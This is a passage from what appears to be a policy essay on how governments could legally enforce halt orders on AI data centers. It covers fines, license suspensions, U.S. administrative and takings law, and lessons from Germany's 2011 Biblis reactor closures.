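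Most companies would probably obey anyway. Anthropic took two models offline in June within hours of receiving an order it disagreed with. Companies care about their reputations and government contracts, and many would not want to break the law. The fine matters for a company that no longer cares about these things, perhaps because it believes it is about to build something worth more.

### Other ways to make a company obey

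Losing the license would cost the owner far more than the fine. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the cost of building a gigawatt of data center capacity at about $50 billion, and without a license the owner could no longer legally earn anything from it. Even a temporary suspension could drive away customers, since SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google allow cancellation within 90 days. A government might hesitate to close a site permanently when its own agencies and hospitals rely on it, so the license should also allow suspensions of a month or two.

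Personal liability affects executives who could otherwise leave shareholders to pay the fine. Under American law, a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report already faces up to ten years in prison. A license could require a named executive to certify each halt, with a similar penalty for lying. The penalty should not extend to the shift manager, who might then hesitate to act, and the license should protect employees who carry out a halt order against their boss's instructions.

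Of these sanctions, only disconnecting a site from the grid physically stops the chips, but a site with its own generators can keep running. In July, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 69 gas turbines at SpaceX's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, with a capacity of more than 1.2 gigawatts. SpaceX built the plant just across the state border from Memphis to avoid permitting. The license would therefore also have to let officials shut off a site's gas supply.

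A refusal to supply new chips would worry a fast-growing company. SpaceX wants to add at least six gigawatts in 2027, using only Nvidia chips. At the lowest rental estimate, that capacity would bring in $72 billion a year. But a ban on new chips does not affect those already installed, so it would not stop a training run that will finish next week.

A court order would be faster, because a federal judge can issue a temporary one within hours. The bill lets the Secretary of Homeland Security refer a case to the Attorney General even before a violation occurs, and the Attorney General can then sue. If an executive defies the order, the judge can jail them for contempt of court, which is probably a stronger threat than any fine in the bill.

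### Fines, juries and the Supreme Court

An American agency may be unable to collect large fines by itself, because the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many lawsuits over money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud through in-house hearings.

The FCC fined four mobile phone companies about $196 million in total over their handling of customers' location data. AT&T and Verizon argued that *Jarkesy* made such fines unconstitutional, but the Court ruled against them 8 to 1 on June 4, 2026.

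The companies lost because FCC fines are less binding than they had thought. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that an FCC fine is not binding until the Justice Department sues and wins. The company can have a jury trial, and the court gives no weight to the FCC's findings. Until then the company can refuse to pay, no interest builds up, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. Experts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Companies Might Consider Nonpayment After Supreme Court Upheld FCC Fine Powers* (2026) expect some companies to consider not paying.

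The Kill Switch Act is unclear about which kind of fine it creates. The Secretary "may assess" a penalty after a hearing, but the bill mentions neither a jury nor how the government would collect the money. If the penalty binds the company immediately, the company will cite *Jarkesy* to argue that it had a right to a jury trial.

The government could reasonably respond that a duty to switch off an AI model on command has no common-law equivalent. The Court in *Jarkesy* noted that securities fraud closely resembles an old common-law claim, and it has let agencies decide cases about duties that don't resemble one. However, the Court also treated the punitive purpose of a fine as the most important factor and warned against extending the exception. Copying the FCC's procedure would be safer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department might decline to sue, so Congress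 could also let the AI regulator bring its own lawsuits.

Even fines that hold up in court would be slow. News reports exposed the phone companies' practices in 2018, the FCC fined the companies in 2024, and the dispute over whether it had the power to do so lasted until 2026. A company deciding whether to stop a training run will not worry much about a jury verdict that is years away.

Unlike a fine, an order to stop doesn't require payment. The Seventh Amendment covers the kinds of claims that historically went before a jury, and requests for an injunction did not. A regulator should therefore be able to halt a site or suspend its license without a jury, which is a good reason to rely on the license more than on fines.

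### Suspending a license under American law

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, limits how quickly they can suspend a license. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(c), an agency must first tell the licensee in writing what conduct or facts might justify the suspension, and give it a chance to show that it complies with the law or to start complying.

The act makes exceptions for willful conduct and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action. The NRC's rule on immediately effective orders uses the same grounds.

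Advance notice makes sense when a company files its logs late, but the safety exception would clearly apply if AI agents were breaking into other companies' computers. A suspicious test score is a harder case. If the regulator acts on one without notice, it should explain in the order why it could not wait, because a court will want evidence that the regulator considered this at the time. Willfulness is easier to prove when a company has ignored an earlier order, since courts generally don't require proof of malice.

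The notice rule may not apply to preset limits, because when a company has to stop under terms it accepted, the agency has arguably not suspended anything.

A company suspended without notice still has a right to a hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court allowed them to act before a hearing, but found the procedure unconstitutional because the trainer could have served the whole suspension before getting one. A three-day site halt could easily have the same flaw. The clause sketched earlier requires a judge to sign within 24 hours, but the company should also get to speak to that judge before the three days are over.

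Section 558(c) also keeps a license for a continuing activity in force until the agency decides on its renewal, provided the company applied on time. This prevents a regulator from closing a site by ignoring its application, but it could undermine the expiring chip licenses described earlier. A company that had requested its next 30-day key could argue that it still had legal permission to run, even though the chips had locked. To rule out that argument, Congress would have to exempt the keys explicitly.

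### Germany's three-month closures in 2011

The German government skipped most of these steps in March 2011 and lost in court. The fullest account is *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of an inquiry by the Hesse state parliament (Hessischer Landtag).

The Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan began on March 11. Three days later, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month "moratorium" on a recent law that had extended the working lives of German reactors. Experts would use the time to review the safety of every plant. On March 15, federal and state leaders agreed to shut the seven oldest reactors during the review.

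The states had to issue the orders because they supervise the plants, but the federal environment ministry sent them the legal reasoning. On March 18, Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to shut down the reactor Biblis A for three months. It also barred RWE from restarting Biblis B, which was already down for maintenance.

Hesse's nuclear officials had seen no immediate need for action at Biblis. They doubted that the short federal justification was lawful, but believed they had to use it. They also decided not to hold a formal hearing for RWE, partly because the federal government had already decided and nothing RWE said could change the outcome. The other states did not hold one either. Baden-Württemberg issued its orders within hours of receiving the ministry's letter.

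RWE sued on April 1. The orders expired in June, before the court ruled, but the case continued because RWE planned to claim damages. On February 27, 2013, Hesse's highest administrative court declared the orders unlawful on two grounds, either of which would have been enough. First, the state had not properly heard RWE. Second, the orders were wrong in substance because they did not meet the conditions in the nuclear statute, the officials had not used their discretion properly, and the closure was disproportionate. Germany's Federal Administrative Court let the decision stand that December because of the missing hearing and did not examine the second ground.

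RWE then claimed about €235 million from Hesse and the federal government. EnBW and E.ON also sued over their closed reactors, for €261 million and €380 million respectively, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*.

EnBW lost its compensation claim in 2016 because it had not challenged its orders when it received them. In April 2011 it had questioned whether the three-month moratorium was legal but announced that it would not go to court. Energy Transition's *EnBW* (2016) reports that the court did not accept fear of losing customers or damaging the company's image as an excuse. The court also refused to count losses after the three months because the order had ended. E.ON, which had also waited until 2014 to make its claim, lost as well, DW reported.

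RWE had the strongest claim because it had sued at once, but it gave the claim up. In December 2016 the reactor operators announced that they would withdraw their lawsuits over the moratorium (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Atomkraftbetreiber kündigen Klagerücknahmen an* (2016)) as part of a larger bargain. The operators would pay about €23.5 billion into a public fund, and the state would take over storing nuclear waste. Thalman, Wehrmann and Wettengel (2016), in *Nuclear utilities waive claims / Scrap bonus for combustion engines?*, cite an estimate that the abandoned claims were worth €600 million to €800 million. The bargain did not settle how much a government owes for an unlawful three-month halt.

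### The later settlement

Those claims are separate from the €2.4 billion (a total reported by Courthouse News) that Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four utilities for the permanent closures. In August 2011 a new law had ended operation at Biblis for good and set closing dates for the remaining reactors, the last in 2022.

Germany's Constitutional Court upheld most of that law in December 2016. It let the government take back the 2010 extensions without compensation, as the environment minister emphasized in Bundesumweltministerium's *Hendricks* (2016). But it required compensation for investments that some companies had made in their plants between October 28, 2010 and March 16, 2011 because they trusted the extensions. It also required compensation for older electricity generation allowances that RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use up in their own reactors.

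In 2020, the same court rejected the government's first attempt at a compensation law. The settlement contract, Bundesumweltministerium's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag* (2021), set compensation at €33.22 per unused megawatt-hour. RWE received €860 million for its allowances and Vattenfall €1.4 billion. In return, the companies ended all their lawsuits and international arbitration over the exit law.

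### What an AI regulator could learn from Biblis

A hearing need not have delayed the Biblis order. Three days passed between the leaders' agreement and the shutdown, enough time to send RWE a draft and ask for comments by the next day. An AI regulator that wants to pause a job could hear the operator by telephone within an hour, or immediately after the pause if an hour is too long to wait.

The hearing probably would not have saved the order, however. The Hessischer Landtag's inquiry concluded that Hesse would have lost on substance anyway. The statute let officials act against conditions that broke the rules or could endanger people, and they had found neither at Biblis. The NRC had made the opposite mistake at Davis-Besse, where it waited for more proof than it needed. The German government really wanted time to reconsider a risk it had previously accepted. That can be a sensible reason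 for a pause, but the law has to allow it. The halt clause sketched earlier therefore includes a seven-day job pause for suspicions that testing could settle.

Whoever signs an order should believe the reasons given in it. Hesse's ministry signed an order whose reasoning its own specialists doubted, and the state and federal governments then spent years blaming each other. The federal government had made the states a political promise to cover the legal consequences, but RWE sued Hesse as well as the federal government. If one authority decides on an order and another signs it, the law should establish in advance which of them pays any compensation.

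The rule under which EnBW lost is worth copying. A company that wants damages should have to challenge the order quickly, say within two weeks, so that officials learn of a possible mistake while they can still correct it and the company cannot hold back a claim for years.

### Can a halted business claim for its property?

American companies could also claim that a halt takes their property without payment. This claim would be harder to prove than in *Cedar Point*, because a halt order doesn't put anyone on the company's land or give the government the use of its chips.

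The closest precedent is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment would move to more useful work. The Supreme Court denied the owners compensation, partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines. The war clearly influenced the decision, so a peacetime court might be less willing to side with the government.

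When deciding whether the government owes compensation, courts now usually weigh the size of the loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected and the character of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A three-day or two-week halt would therefore rarely require compensation. A closure of several years might, because AI chips, unlike land, may be worthless by the time it ends.

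A company has a stronger claim to compensation if the government sold it a right. RWE (2026) reports that in August 2026 it settled its claims against the US Department of the Interior over its offshore wind leases for $1.22 billion and gave up the leases. A settlement is not a legal precedent, and the amount reflects bargaining. Still, a government that intends to halt data centers should avoid licenses that, like a lease, promise uninterrupted operation for a fixed number of years.

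### Who should pay for a needless halt

A lawful halt can still prove unnecessary, since testers may have good reason to suspect a dangerous ability, pause the training run for a week and find nothing. Germany's courts never had to decide who should bear that kind of loss, because the Biblis orders were unlawful. In the United States, the company would normally bear it, because federal law protects the government from most damages claims over officials' policy judgments.

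Leaving the loss with the operator is simple, and it gives the operator a reason to keep good logs and answer questions before anyone orders a halt. But the regulator pays nothing for its mistakes, and the operator has a strong reason to contest each order. The loss would also be large. RWE put its loss from three months without Biblis at €235 million, while a one-gigawatt data center would lose about $3 billion in rent over the same period, by the lowest estimate.

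Customers are worse placed to bear the loss because they have no influence over the site's safety. How much of it they bear will depend mostly on their contracts. A cloud company will want customers to keep paying during a halt, and large customers will refuse. Small ones may have no choice, so the license could at least require the company to suspend their bills.

Insurance could spread the loss, but ordinary business interruption policies usually require physical damage. For this reason, most American courts rejected claims from restaurants and shops that governments had closed during the pandemic. A special policy without that requirement might be cheap. If a needless three-day halt cost a site about $100 million and happened once every 50 years, the fair premium would be $2 million a year, which is less than 0.02 percent of the site's annual rent.

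Insurers would worry about many halts happening at once. If a flaw in shared software stopped 20 such sites for two weeks, the claims would exceed $9 billion. Insurers would also struggle to estimate how often a future government will order halts. No policy should cover a halt that the company caused by hiding an incident.

If the state pays compensation, officials have a reason to be careful and companies have less reason to resist. But officials may become too reluctant to suspend a license. The NRC hesitated at Davis-Besse even though it would not have borne the cost, and an official whose agency had to pay $20 million a day from its own budget would hesitate more. The money should therefore come from the national treasury or from a levy on all licensees. American reactor owners already share the cost of a serious accident through a similar pool.

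A mixture seems fairest. The operator could bear the cost of the first three days of any halt, like an insurance deductible. If the suspicion proved unfounded, the state would pay the site's fixed costs for the remaining days, but not its lost profits. On the earlier estimate for Colossus 2, a needless two-week halt would cost the owner about $59 million and the state about $216 million. If the order was unlawful, the state should pay more, including proven lost profits, provided the company challenged the order in time. A company whose own violation caused the halt should get nothing.

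### What changes when the company agrees in advance

A halt clause in the original license would weaken a later property claim, because the company could not reasonably have expected to operate without interruption. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A pesticide maker had given the government trade secrets while a statute allowed officials to use and disclose them, so it could not claim compensation when they did. The German Constitutional Court's decision is consistent with this reasoning, because it protected investments that companies had made while the law encouraged them to expect longer lives for their reactors.

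The company's advance agreement has limits. The raisin case discussed earlier showed that the Supreme Court will not treat every business activity as a favor that the government can trade for property rights. The company would also have agreed only to the halts that the clause describes. If an official ignored the required finding or let an order run past its expiry date, the clause would support the company's case in court.

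The same precision matters to lenders. A bank can estimate the cost of a three-day halt that requires a judge's signature and has a set rule on compensation, but if the site can be stopped for any reason and for any length of time, the bank has no way to estimate the cost and will charge more or refuse to lend. If a company borrows $40 billion to build a one-gigawatt data center, each extra tenth of a percentage point of interest costs $40 million a year. That is 20 times the fair insurance premium in the earlier example, so a vague clause could cost much more than the halts.

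Lenders' concern about suspensions would depend on what the site earns. At the top rental price of $50 billion a year per gigawatt, a site recovers its construction cost in about a year, and a halt of a few days hardly matters. At $12 billion, recovery takes more than four years, before counting running costs, and a long suspension could leave the owner unable to repay its debts. The license should give lenders prompt notice of any order and let them propose a new operator before the regulator revokes it. Loan contracts would also need to distinguish a temporary halt from the loss of the license, or a three-day suspension could entitle the bank to demand full repayment.

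Lenders already know from the June order against Anthropic that the government can stop a company's models on terms nobody agreed in advance. A license with clear suspension terms might therefore reduce the cost of borrowing, but nobody can measure the effect until someone finances a data center under one.

Existing sites are the hardest case, because their owners and lenders never agreed to a halt clause. The government could impose one by statute, but it would then face the strongest property claims at the sites that matter most today. It could instead offer owners something they want, such as permission to expand, in exchange for accepting the clause. That could persuade an owner growing as quickly as SpaceX.
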